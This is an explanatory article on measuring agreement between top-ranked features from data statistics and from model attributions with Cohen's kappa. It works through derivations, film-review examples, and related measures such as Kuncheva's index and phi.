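# Using Cohen's kappa to compare important features in the data with important features in the model

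## Data-level statistics and model-level attributions

Simple statistics can rank the inputs in a dataset by importance, based on how closely each is associated with the outcome. Attributions can rank the same inputs by how much each affects a trained model's output. The two rankings may differ, and Cohen's kappa measures how far their top inputs agree, allowing for agreement by chance.

In one collection of film reviews, the word "Spielberg" appears more often in positive reviews than in negative ones, because many of Steven Spielberg's films were well reviewed. This statistic doesn't show whether a classifier trained on the collection relies on the word. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to 10,662 review sentences and inspected its weights. "Spielberg" had a large positive weight,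 as did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". Among the negative words, "seagal", the name of an actor in martial-arts films, had a larger weight than "failure". Because a logistic regression has one weight per word, its weights show much of what the model relies on. A deep network or a forest of a thousand trees doesn't have one weight per word, so its reliance on each word has to be measured separately.

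A feature is one input variable to a model, such as a column in a table, a word, or a token (a unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model processes). The label is the outcome the model learns to predict. A data-level statistic measures the association between a feature and the label in the dataset, without using the model under study. A model-level attribution measures how much a feature contributes to a trained model's output.

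### Scoring features from the data

Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. Uncertainty here means entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit when two classes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. For example, a table in a statistics lecture from Carnegie Mellon University covers ten documents, some in the class "auto" and the rest outside it, and counts the word positions where "car" appears.

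| | "car" | any other word | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto | 13 | 598 | 611 |
| not auto | 0 | 696 | 696 |
| total | 13 | 1,294 | 1,307 |

The auto class holds 611 of the 1,307 positions, so the entropy of the class is 0.997 bits. If the word is "car", the class is always auto, so the entropy is 0. If it is any other word, the shares are 598/1,294 and 696/1,294, and the entropy is 0.996 bits. Weighting each case by its frequency gives (13/1,307) × 0 + (1,294/1,307) × 0.996 = 0.986 bits. The mutual information is the drop from 0.997 to 0.986, or 0.011 bits. This is small for a word that predicts the class perfectly whenever it appears, because mutual information also depends on how common the word is, and "car" appears at only 13 positions.

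To get a top-k list, one scores every feature and keeps the k highest. Stanford NLP's textbook page *Mutual information* does this for news stories and finds "london", "uk" and "british" among the highest-scoring terms for the class UK.

The chi-square statistic compares the counts in the table with the counts expected if word and class were independent. The expected count of "car" in the auto class is 13 × 611/1,307 ≈ 6.1, and the table has 13. Squaring the gap in each cell, dividing by the expected count and adding up the four cells gives about 15. Unlike mutual information, chi-square grows with the dataset, so copying every document once would double it. Stanford NLP's *Chi-square feature selection* gives the example of the word "export" and the class "poultry" in about 800,000 news stories. They occur together in 49 stories, compared with an expected 6.6, and chi-square is 284, far above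 the 10.83 needed for significance at the 0.001 level. The mutual information from the same counts is only 0.00011 bits. A large chi-square is therefore strong evidence that a word and a class are associated, but the word may still reveal little about the class. Nearly all of the 284 comes from the one cell with a tiny expected count, so chi-square can also move rare words up a ranking.

Log-odds scores compare how often each class uses a word. The odds of "car" are 13 to 598 in the auto class and 0 to 696 outside it. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds, which is infinite here. The usual fix is to add a small number to every count. Adding 0.5 makes the ratio 31 and its natural logarithm 3.4. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) used smoothed log-odds to find the words that divide Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches about abortion. Many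 of the top-ranked words were oddities such as the stem "bankruptci", because rare words have the noisiest estimates and so the most extreme ones. Dividing each score by its standard error moved words about women and their rights to the top for one party and words about babies to the top for the other. The same division gives "car" a modest 2.4. Log-odds scores have a sign, unlike mutual information and chi-square, so a ranking by strength uses their absolute values.

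For a numerical column such as age or blood pressure, the simplest score is the standardized mean difference. It is the mean in one class minus the mean in the other, divided by the standard deviation within the classes, so it detects only differences in means. Fievet's *XAItest*, the guide to a software package for biologists, describes a dataset of 100 samples with a two-peaked column that helps to separate the classes although their means barely differ. A t-test, which also compares means, gave that column a p-value of 0.21, ranking it behind four columns of pure noise. Three importance scores from trained models all ranked it third out of 14.

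### Scoring features from the model

SHAP divides a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's share is a weighted average of the rise in profit when that person joins, taken over every group of colleagues who might already be there. In a model, the features correspond to the employees and the prediction to the profit. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They start from the average prediction, reveal the features of one input one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in the prediction that follows. The order affects the credit, so SHAP averages over all orders. The credits add up to the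 difference between this prediction and the average one. For a linear model with independent features, each credit is the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, so a feature with weight 2, value 3 and mean 1 gets 4. Most models cannot run with features missing, so an implementation has to fill in substitute values, and the choice of substitutes determines whether the attributions are true to the model or true to the data.

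Integrated gradients suit neural networks and other models whose output has a gradient, meaning a rate of change with respect to each feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent a word. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and accumulate the gradient along the way:

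IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. The gradient at the input alone can miss a feature's contribution, because the feature can change the output a lot before the function flattens out and its gradient becomes zero. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), and 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough in practice.

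Shapley values and integrated gradients can give different attributions for the same prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). In a Shapley calculation from that baseline, if x₁ is raised first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ is raised, so x₂ is credited with the whole increase to 1. In the opposite order x₁ is credited, so each feature averages ½. Integrated gradients follow the straight path from baseline to input, where x₁ is always the smaller number and alone changes the output, so x₁ is credited with the full 1. Neither result is a mistake, so a model-level list of important features depends in part on the attribution method.

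Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values across the examples, which breaks the feature's link with the label, and measures how much worse the model predicts. It requires neither gradients nor game theory. Breiman introduced the method for ensembles of decision trees in *Random Forests*. In one test, forests predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, and a forest with that vote as its only feature did about as well as one with all 16. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) divide the model's loss (its average penalty for wrong predictions) with the feature shuffled by its loss with the feature intact. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and Breiman's fourth vote would have a ratio near 3.

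Permutation importance requires the true labels because it describes the model's accuracy, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients describe its output. When features depend on each other, shuffling one of them creates combinations that the training data never contained, such as a two-year-old who is six feet tall. The score then reflects how the model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that it can be "highly misleading".

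### From single predictions to one ranking

Permutation importance gives one number per feature for a whole dataset. SHAP and integrated gradients give one number per feature for each prediction. Those are local attributions, and ranking the features for the model as a whole, a global ranking, means combining them. The usual method is to average absolute values. If φᵢⱼ is the attribution of feature j in example i, and there are N examples, the global score is

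Iⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, sort the features by this score and keep the k largest.

To measure how much a model relies on a word, it is better to take the absolute values of the word's attributions before averaging them, because positive and negative attributions otherwise cancel. Suppose the word "long" adds 0.4 to the score of half the reviews and subtracts 0.4 from the other half. The model uses the word, but its average attribution is 0, while the average of the absolute values is 0.4. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses the plain average to play down features with mixed signs and the average of absolute values to pick out the most active features regardless of sign.

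Averaging absolute SHAP values discards their direction. Kim and colleagues construct a model with output a(x₁² − E[x₁²]) + cx₂, where E denotes the mean, the two features are independent and x₁ is symmetric around zero. For large enough a, x₁ ranks first by SHAP, yet a linear fit to the model's output gives x₁ a slope of zero. A data-level statistic that measures linear trends would also miss such a feature, and the two lists of important features would differ for that reason alone.

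Averaging a feature's attributions also combines how strongly it acts and how often it acts into one number. A word that shifts the model's output by 1.0 on one review in a hundred has the same average as a word that shifts it by 0.01 on every review. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) kept the individual attributions in a study of mortality among 14,407 people, so they could identify risk factors that had large effects on only a few of them. For text, *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) describes a problem with summing instead of averaging. Local scores are noisy, and adding up the scores of every occurrence can give a word like "the" a high total even if it is irrelevant to the model.

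Ranking discards the distances between scores. In Fievet's data, the two-peaked column ranked third by SHAP with a score of 0.0007, behind columns at 0.25 and 0.24. After Fievet removed those two columns and retrained the model, the two-peaked column scored 0.42. A feature in a top-k list can therefore have a large score or a negligible one, depending on the other features.

### Reasons to compare the two levels

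Much of the interest comes from worry about shortcuts, which Chen and colleagues describe as unintended strategies that fail on new data. For example, a classifier that relies on the name "Spielberg" may label reviews of a bad Spielberg film as positive. Wang and Culotta also give a more serious example, in which online comments that mention certain ethnic groups are more often toxic because those groups are often targets of harassment. A classifier that learns this correlation may flag harmless comments about them. A data-level ranking shows which shortcuts are present in the training data, and a model-level ranking helps to show whether the model uses them.

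Agreement between the lists does not show that a correlation is genuine. "Masterpiece", a genuine sign of sentiment, and "Spielberg", a spurious one, could both rank near the top of the data-level and model-level lists. To distinguish such words, Wang and Culotta looked for pairs of sentences with similar wording around different words. A positive sentence containing "under the direction of spielberg" closely matched another positive sentence with "kevin" in the same place, which suggests that the name did not make the review favourable.

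Other analysts want to learn about the data from the model. Fievet's package is for biologists who hope a model's explanations will identify important gene measurements that a t-test misses. Fisher and colleagues similarly hope that some well-performing models place the same importance on a variable as the process that generated the data. But drawing conclusions about the data from a model is risky. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, then fitted a linear model to it. As they made the true relationship more curved, the model began to put weight on irrelevant features. An attribution method could describe that model perfectly and still mislead a doctor about the patients. A data-level ranking offers a partial check because irrelevant features should score low, though a relevant feature can also score low if the statistic can't detect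 its pattern, as the two-peaked column shows.

### A running example

An invented classifier makes the comparison concrete. It labels film reviews as positive or negative from n = 20 features, each of which records whether a particular word occurs in the review. All 20 words are candidates at both levels. Mutual information with the label ranks them at the data level, and the mean absolute SHAP value over the same reviews ranks them at the model level. The top k = 5 words from each ranking are these:

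| Rank | Data level | Model level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | masterpiece | boring |
| 2 | boring | dull |
| 3 | spielberg | worst |
| 4 | enjoyable | masterpiece |
| 5 | failure | moving |

"Masterpiece" and "boring" are on both lists, so the overlap is m = 2. Three words are only on the data-level list, three are only on the model-level list, and the remaining 12 are on neither. "Spielberg" has the third-highest mutual information but is not in the model's top five, which is some evidence that this classifier did not rely on the name, though the word could still rank sixth. Two unrelated lists of five words would often share one or two by chance, and Cohen's kappa takes this into account.

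## Cohen's kappa for two lists of top-ranked features

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in psychology in 1960 to measure how far two judges agree when they sort the same items into categories. Doctors use it to check whether they read test results in the same way. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the example of two obstetricians who each marked 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal. One marked 6 as abnormal, and the other marked the same 6 and 3 more, so they agreed on 17 of the 20, or 85%. If they had marked recordings as abnormal at random, at the same rates of 30% and 45%, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, 0.85 − 0.52 = 0.33, divided by the most that was possible, 1 − 0.52 = 0.48, which gives 0.69.

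Cohen's kappa applies to two lists of top features in the same way. The n candidate features replace the recordings, and the two ranking methods replace the doctors. Each method marks every feature as "top" or "not top". Unlike the doctors, each method must mark exactly k features as top, which makes the formula much simpler.

### Deriving the formula

If m features are on both lists, each list has k − m features of its own, and the remaining n − 2k + m features are on neither.

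| | Model level: top | Model level: not top | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data level: top | m | k − m | k |
| Data level: not top | k − m | n − 2k + m | n − k |
| Total | k | n − k | n |

In the film-review example, with 20 words and lists of five, the four cells are 2, 3, 3 and 12.

The two methods agree on the features in the top-left and bottom-right cells, so the observed agreement is

p₀ = (m + n − 2k + m) / n = 1 − 2(k − m)/n

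For the agreement expected by chance, suppose the two sets of marks are unrelated. Each method marks a share k/n of the features as top. Both then mark a given feature as top with probability (k/n)², and both leave it out with probability (1 − k/n)². The sum of the two is

pₑ = (k/n)² + (1 − k/n)² = 1 − 2k(n − k)/n²

Kappa is (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ). The numerator works out as 2(nm − k²)/n² and the denominator as 2k(n − k)/n². The factor 2/n² cancels, leaving

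κ = (nm − k²) / (k(n − k))

For the film reviews this is (20 × 2 − 25)/(5 × 15) = 15/75 = 0.20.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by nk puts it in a form that is easier to interpret:

κ = (m/k − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

Here m/k is the overlap share, the fraction of one list that also appears on the other. If the lists are unrelated, each feature on one list has a chance of k/n of being on the other, so the overlap share would be k/n on average. Kappa corrects the overlap share for this chance overlap. The film-review lists have an overlap share of 0.40, and chance alone would produce 0.25. The difference is 0.15 and the largest possible difference is 0.75, so kappa is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

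Kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, a form that Vanbelle and colleagues find easier to understand. The two methods mark 6 of the 20 words differently (30%), while unrelated lists would differ on 37.5%. The ratio is 0.8, so kappa is 0.2.

### Raw agreement, overlap share and Jaccard similarity

Two lists of five from 20 features can share between none and all five. The table gives four measures for each case.

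| Features on both lists (m) | Raw agreement | Overlap share | Jaccard similarity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raw agreement is the most misleading of the four. If the lists have only one word in common, the methods still agree on 12 of the 20 words, because neither method picked 11 of them. Unrelated lists would agree on 12.5 words on average, so kappa is slightly below zero. Raw agreement is even more misleading when the top features are a small part of the candidate set. With 1,000 candidates and two top-10 lists that share nothing, the methods agree on 980 features, or 98%. The same problem occurs when raters classify people. The statistics notes *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*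 describe a pair of raters who agreed on 68% of their subjects, which was no more than chance would produce.

Vanbelle and colleagues explain this by treating raw agreement as an average of the agreement on positive marks and the agreement on negative marks, weighted by the share of each kind of mark. With one shared word, agreement is 0.20 on the top words and 11/15, or 0.73, on the others. The top words have a weight of only a quarter, so the weighted average is 0.60.

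The overlap share avoids this problem because it leaves out the features that neither method picked. (It is the same as the positive agreement in the last paragraph, also called the Dice coefficient or F1 score.) But its average value under chance is k/n, which can be high in small datasets. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) used an uncorrected overlap share to compare the top SHAP features of different models, on datasets with 7 to 30 features. With seven features, two unrelated top-5 lists would have an average overlap share of 5/7, or 0.71, which a reader could easily mistake for strong agreement. The study also used Cohen's kappa, but to choose the classifiers with the best predictions.

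Jaccard similarity is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of k features that share m, it is m/(2k − m). If the overlap share is s, Jaccard similarity is s/(2 − s), so the two measures contain the same information and choosing between them is a matter of taste. Neither corrects for the overlap expected by chance.

When n and k are fixed, all four measures rise with m, so they rank any set of comparisons in the same order. An analyst who only wants to know which of three models has the list closest to the data-level list could use any of the four measures. Kappa is more useful for judging a single comparison, because a kappa of zero is the average result for unrelated lists.

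### Other ways to define chance

That zero depends on the definition of chance, and Vanbelle and colleagues describe three common definitions in terms of coin tosses. In Cohen's version, each rater tosses a biased coin whose probability of heads is the share of items that rater marked as positive. In Scott's pi, an older measure, both raters toss the same biased coin, whose probability of heads is the average of their two shares. When both raters mark the same share of items, as they do with two top-k lists, the coins are identical and Cohen's kappa equals Scott's pi.

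The remaining definition assumes that each rater marks each feature with a probability of 50%. Chance agreement is then always 50%, and kappa becomes 2p₀ − 1. This is a poor model of a top-k list, since a method that has to pick 5 features out of 20 can't mark half of them. The resulting values are also misleading. Two lists with one word in common would score 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20, although they share fewer words than chance predicts. Unrelated lists would score (1 − 2k/n)² on average instead of zero, which is 0.25 for the film reviews and close to 1 when k is a tiny part of n. Anyone using statistical software for this comparison should check which definition it applies.

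### Kappa as a correlation

Suppose one writes a column of 20 numbers for the film-review words, with a 1 for each word on the data-level list and a 0 for every other word, and then does the same for the model-level list. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns is the phi coefficient, which machine-learning researchers call the Matthews correlation coefficient. For a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row,

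φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

With the cells from the table of features, ad − bc is m(n − 2k + m) − (k − m)², which simplifies to nm − k². The rows and the columns both have totals k and n − k, so the square root in phi's denominator is k(n − k). Phi is therefore (nm − k²)/(k(n − k)), which equals kappa.

Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, prove that the two measures are equal for any symmetric table, including tables with more than two categories. In the two-by-two case, kappa is the harmonic mean of two numbers and phi is their geometric mean. When the table is symmetric, the two numbers are equal, so kappa and phi are equal too. The kappa of 0.20 for the film reviews is therefore also the correlation between the two columns of marks.

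### The same formula in feature selection

Researchers on feature selection, the task of choosing a small set of useful features before or while training a model, arrived at this formula without starting from kappa. In *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, Kuncheva (2007) studied a procedure that starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves a classifier. The procedure estimates each improvement from a random split of the data, so repeated runs can select different features. Kuncheva wanted to measure how similar two selections of the same size were.

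The index had to rise with the number of shared features. It had to have limits that don't depend on n or k, with the maximum for identical sets, and it had to have a constant value for sets drawn at random. Kuncheva met these conditions by dividing the observed overlap minus the expected overlap by the maximum overlap minus the expected overlap. To find the expected overlap, treat one set as fixed and draw k features at random from the n candidates without replacement. The number that falls in the fixed set follows the hypergeometric distribution, the one that describes drawing coloured balls from an urn, and its mean is k²/n. The maximum is k, so the index is

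(m − k²/n) / (k − k²/n) = (nm − k²) / (k(n − k))

Kuncheva's index is the same as Cohen's kappa, although the two start from slightly different ideas of chance. With Cohen's coin flips, the number of features marked as top can vary, while Kuncheva's random sets always contain exactly k. The formulas agree because the expected overlap is k²/n in both cases. In Kuncheva's worked example, two runs on ten features share two of their top three, so the index is (20 − 9)/21 = 0.52. For the film reviews, the expected overlap is 25/20 = 1.25 words. The observed overlap of 2 is 0.75 above that, out of a possible 3.75, which gives a kappa of 0.2.

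Kuncheva also compared the corrected index with Jaccard similarity and a Hamming-distance measure equivalent to raw agreement. Across ten random orderings of ten features, only the corrected index stayed near zero for every list length. Jaccard similarity rose as the lists grew, and raw agreement was high for very short and very long lists and lower in between. On a real spam-detection dataset of 4,601 emails with 57 features, mostly word frequencies, the corrected index averaged about 0.6 over all pairs of ten runs.

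By early 2018 there were at least 15 measures of this kind. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) tested them against five requirements, similar to Kuncheva's but stricter, and none met all five. Kuncheva's index failed only because it requires every set to have the same size. The paper proposes a replacement that works for any number of sets of any size. It proves that the new measure equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs when the set size is constant, and equals Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, when there are two categories. So using Fleiss' kappa to compare top-k lists from several models gives the average of the kappas for all pairs. An earlier paper, *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection* (Nogueira and Brown, 2016), found that Pearson's correlation also has all the properties desired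 in such a measure, which is consistent with kappa and phi being equal for lists of the same length.

### Lists of unequal length

Some methods don't produce a list of fixed length. An analyst might keep every word with a significant chi-square score, or use a model whose training sets most of its weights to exactly zero. If one list has k₁ features and the other has k₂, the general formula for a two-by-two table gives

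κ = 2(nm − k₁k₂) / (k₁(n − k₂) + k₂(n − k₁))

With k₁ = k₂ = k this reduces to the earlier formula. With different lengths, kappa can't reach 1. The longer list must contain features that the shorter one lacks, and each of them counts as a disagreement. If k₁ is the smaller number, the largest possible overlap is k₁, and kappa is then

2k₁(n − k₂) / (k₁(n − k₂) + k₂(n − k₁))

This maximum is below 1 whenever k₂ is larger than k₁, because k₂(n − k₁) is then larger than k₁(n − k₂). For lists of 5 and 8 words out of 20, it is 0.67. One obstetrician called 6 recordings abnormal, and the other called those 6 and 3 more abnormal, so their kappa of 0.69 was the highest possible with those counts. The maximum for phi is also below 1, but slightly higher than for kappa, at 0.71 for lists of 5 and 8.

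Nogueira and colleagues argue against rescaling the measure so that a short list wholly inside a longer one scores 1. They tested a measure with that property on a collection in which half the sets had one more feature than the other half, and it gave a perfect score although the sets differed. They hold that a measure should reach its maximum only when the sets are identical, as kappa does. Still, an analyst who gets 0.6 from lists of unequal length needs to know whether the highest possible score for those lengths was 0.67 or 0.95. The easiest solution is to rank the features in both the data and the model and cut both rankings at the same k.

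### Objections to kappa

Critics have complained for decades that kappa depends on prevalence, the share of items in each category. When nearly all items belong to one category, chance agreement is high, so two raters can agree on almost every item and still have a low kappa. Feature lists often have this imbalance. For example, if two top-5 lists drawn from 100 candidates share two features, raw agreement is 94% but kappa is only 0.37.

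The objection that kappa depends on prevalence is much weaker for lists of fixed length. In a clinic, prevalence depends on which patients come in, so two studies of equally skilled doctors can report different kappas only because their patients differ. In a comparison of top-k lists, the analyst sets the prevalence, k/n, and it is the same for both methods. The low kappa also describes the two lists better than the count of 94 agreements does, because 92 of those agreements concern features that neither method picked, and the lists share only two of their five features. Kappas from comparisons with different n or k are still not directly comparable.

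Some critics would replace kappa with a coefficient that is less sensitive to prevalence, such as the fair-coin version or Gwet's AC1. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of many such coefficients, describes AC1 as an attempt to correct kappa's distortions when agreement is very high or very low. But AC1 is a bad choice for feature lists. On the film reviews, it gives 0.36 to lists with one word in common and 0.20 to lists with none. Other critics recommend reporting agreement on positive and negative marks separately. This is also good advice for two top-k lists, where it means reporting the overlap share beside kappa.

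A related complaint is that kappa favors raters who use the categories at different rates. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that, for the same raw agreement, kappa is lower for raters with similar rates. For example, two lists of five out of 20 features that share one feature have a raw agreement of 60% and a kappa of −0.07. A list of one and a list of nine that share one feature also have a raw agreement of 60%, but their kappa is 0.12. This may not be a fault, since the only feature on the short list is also on the long one. The difference in kappa can't arise between lists of equal length, where raw agreement determines kappa.

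Delgado and Tibau make the strongest case against kappa. They show that a worse classifier can get a higher kappa than a better one, while the Matthews coefficient (phi) ranks the two correctly. The discrepancy grows as the errors become more unevenly spread over the cells of the table, although with two classes the measures behave consistently if the classifier raises no false alarms. Two lists of equal length always split their disagreements evenly, with k − m features in each of the two disagreement cells. Delgado and Tibau prove that kappa equals phi in this case. Their argument is a good reason to use phi for lists of very different lengths, or at least to report both measures.

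The verbal labels for kappa are harder to defend. Most of them go back to *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which introduced them to discuss how well two neurologists agreed on diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. Using four diagnostic classes, the neurologists agreed on 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans, which corresponds to kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for that example. The table shows where the film-review lists would fall.

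| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label | Shared words (n = 20, k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | 0 or 1 |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | 2 |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | None possible |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 3 |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 4 |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | 5 |

One more shared word moves the comparison from "slight" to "moderate", and no pair of lists can be rated "fair". Nogueira and colleagues use a different scale, from Fleiss, with only three grades, where kappa below 0.40 is poor and above 0.75 is excellent. Four shared words out of five, with a kappa of 0.73, would get the middle grade on that scale.

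When the lists have a fixed length, an analyst doesn't need verbal labels for kappa. The numbers n, k and m fully determine kappa, so a report can state that the lists share two of five words, compared with 1.25 expected by chance, and let readers judge the agreement. The analyst can also easily calculate the probability of such an overlap between unrelated lists, which is more informative than a label.

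### Two studies that used kappa on features

In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) used Fleiss' kappa to test whether models that perform about equally well rely on the same features. The models predicted what a car would do in a traffic scene, such as steering left at low speed, and the researchers wanted to identify the road user that had caused the action. The features described the positions and movements of the car and another object relative to each other. They trained 100 models made of decision trees and 116 graph neural networks, which process a scene as a network of related objects. All 100 tree models performed within 5% of the best tree model, and 32 of the graph neural networks performed within 5% of the best graph neural network. For each scene, they ranked each model's features by absolute SHAP value, took the top k for every k from 1 to 20, and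 calculated kappa across the models.

The tree models agreed much more than the neural networks at every list length except k = 1, and kappa for the most influential features was between 0.6 and 0.9. The neural networks agreed less as the lists grew longer. Spieker and colleagues conclude that the models share their most important features and differ on the less important ones.

Kappa may fall with k for a simpler reason, which is how chance agreement was calculated. The paper's description of chance agreement refers to a uniform distribution and cites the fair-coin version of kappa, but it also mentions the overall share of relevant features, so it isn't clear which version was used. With the fair-coin version, unrelated lists drawn from the neural networks' 45 features would score about 0.91 at k = 1, 0.60 at k = 5, 0.31 at k = 10 and 0.01 at k = 20. Kappa would then fall steeply even for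 unrelated lists, and a value of 0.6 for short lists would be weak evidence of agreement.

The gap between the two kinds of model is more reliable, because the tree models had 42 features, nearly as many as the neural networks, so the choice of chance term would affect both similarly. Spieker and colleagues also compared the full rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the neural networks, where 32 random rankings would average about 0.03. Disagreement of this size also matters for comparisons with the data, because a single data-level list can't match two equally accurate models that have different top lists.

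Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, applied Cohen's kappa to the words of individual texts. They asked four language models to classify a text and then pick out the words that supported the answer. People had highlighted words in the same texts for the same purpose. Every word in the text was a candidate, and the model and the human annotators were the two raters. Brandl and Eberle calculated kappa for each text the model had classified correctly and averaged the results.

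They considered the F1 score, which is more common in this kind of work, but rejected it because it doesn't correct for chance agreement and is higher when annotators highlight more of the text. If two people each highlight half the words at random, their F1 score will be about 0.5, and if they each highlight a tenth, it will be about 0.1. Kappa will be about zero in both cases.

Agreement depended heavily on the task. For short film-review sentences, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, with a few values near 0.3 for Danish and Italian translations. For news articles about forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48. The lowest values came from articles about the abuse of vulnerable people, where the evidence is often implicit. Agreement was higher for excessive overtime, which has clearer keywords such as "hours" and "day". Kappa was between 0.12 and 0.24 for claims about climate change,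 where the raters had to separate supporting words from contradicting ones.

Neither the models nor the people had to pick a fixed number of words, so the lists usually had different lengths, and kappa cannot reach 1 when the lengths differ. Brandl and Eberle describe their results with Landis and Koch's labels, under which the best model on the climate claims is "fair" at 0.24 and the others are "slight". It is more useful to compare the models' scores with how well people agree with one another on the same task. The three annotators of the climate claims had an average pairwise kappa of 0.36. The best model's 0.24 looks much better against 0.36 than against 1, although the two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Brandl and Eberle compared the models with the annotators' combined highlights.

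## Choosing the candidate features, the cut-off and the treatment of order

Kappa depends on the number of candidate features, n, the length of the lists, k, and their overlap, m. Only m is a result of the comparison. The analyst chooses the candidate features and the list length, and also decides what counts as one feature and whether the order within the lists matters. These decisions can change kappa by 0.2 or more with no change to the data or the model.

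### Which features count as candidates

The two film-review lists share two of five words, and kappa is 0.20 because the words came from a set of only 20. The table shows what kappa would be if the same lists came from larger sets.

| Candidate features (n) | Shared words expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.40 |

Kappa approaches 0.40, the overlap share, and can't exceed it. If s is the overlap share, the gap between s and kappa is

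s − κ = (1 − s) × (k/n) / (1 − k/n)

When the top list is 1% of the candidates, the gap is at most about 0.01. The chance correction is therefore tiny for a large vocabulary, and an analyst doesn't need to know whether the vocabulary has 5,000 words or 50,000. In a small table, the number of candidates matters a lot, since the same two lists would have a kappa of 0.31 if there were 40 candidates instead of 20.

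Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, shows the same effect on a table of 500 yes-or-no judgments. Two raters both said yes to 227 items, disagreed on 81 and both said no to 192, which gives a kappa of 0.675. Evans then kept adding items to which both said no, up to about 40,000, and kappa rose towards 0.849. That limit is the F-measure, which for two top-k lists equals the overlap share. Evans recommends the F-measure where nobody can count the items to which both raters would say no, as when comparing the results of two internet searches.

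The candidate set should contain the features that either method could have placed on its top list. Suppose the analyst pads the 20 film-review words with 80 dictionary words that occur in none of the reviews. The added words have zero mutual information and zero SHAP values, so neither method could have picked them. Kappa still rises from 0.20 to 0.37, because it counts 80 more agreements on words where the methods could not have disagreed. Padding can also change kappa's sign. Two lists with one word in common have a kappa of −0.07 with 20 candidates, zero with 25 and 0.16 with 100.

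Padding is easy to add by accident. Columns with the same value in every row are padding, and so are words that a minimum-frequency rule has already removed from both searches. A word like "the" is different. Both methods can score it, so its absence from both lists is a real agreement and it should stay. (Counting only the features on at least one of the lists is the opposite mistake, and makes kappa negative whenever the lists differ.)

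Features that only one method can choose can lower kappa for a reason unrelated to what the model learned. For example, mutual information can rank every word in the reviews, but the model might accept only the 2,000 most common ones. A rarer word on the data-level list then cannot appear on the model's list. It is usually better to rank only the 2,000 shared words at both levels, and to report separately any strong predictor that the model never receives.

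### The length of the lists

The film-review lists give a different kappa at every length.

| List length (k) | Shared words (m) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.20 |

Suppose the sixth word is "dull" at the data level and "spielberg" at the model level. Each word is already on the other level's list, so lists of six would share four words and kappa would rise to 0.52. Reporting only k = 5 would therefore give a very different picture of the same classifier than reporting only k = 6.

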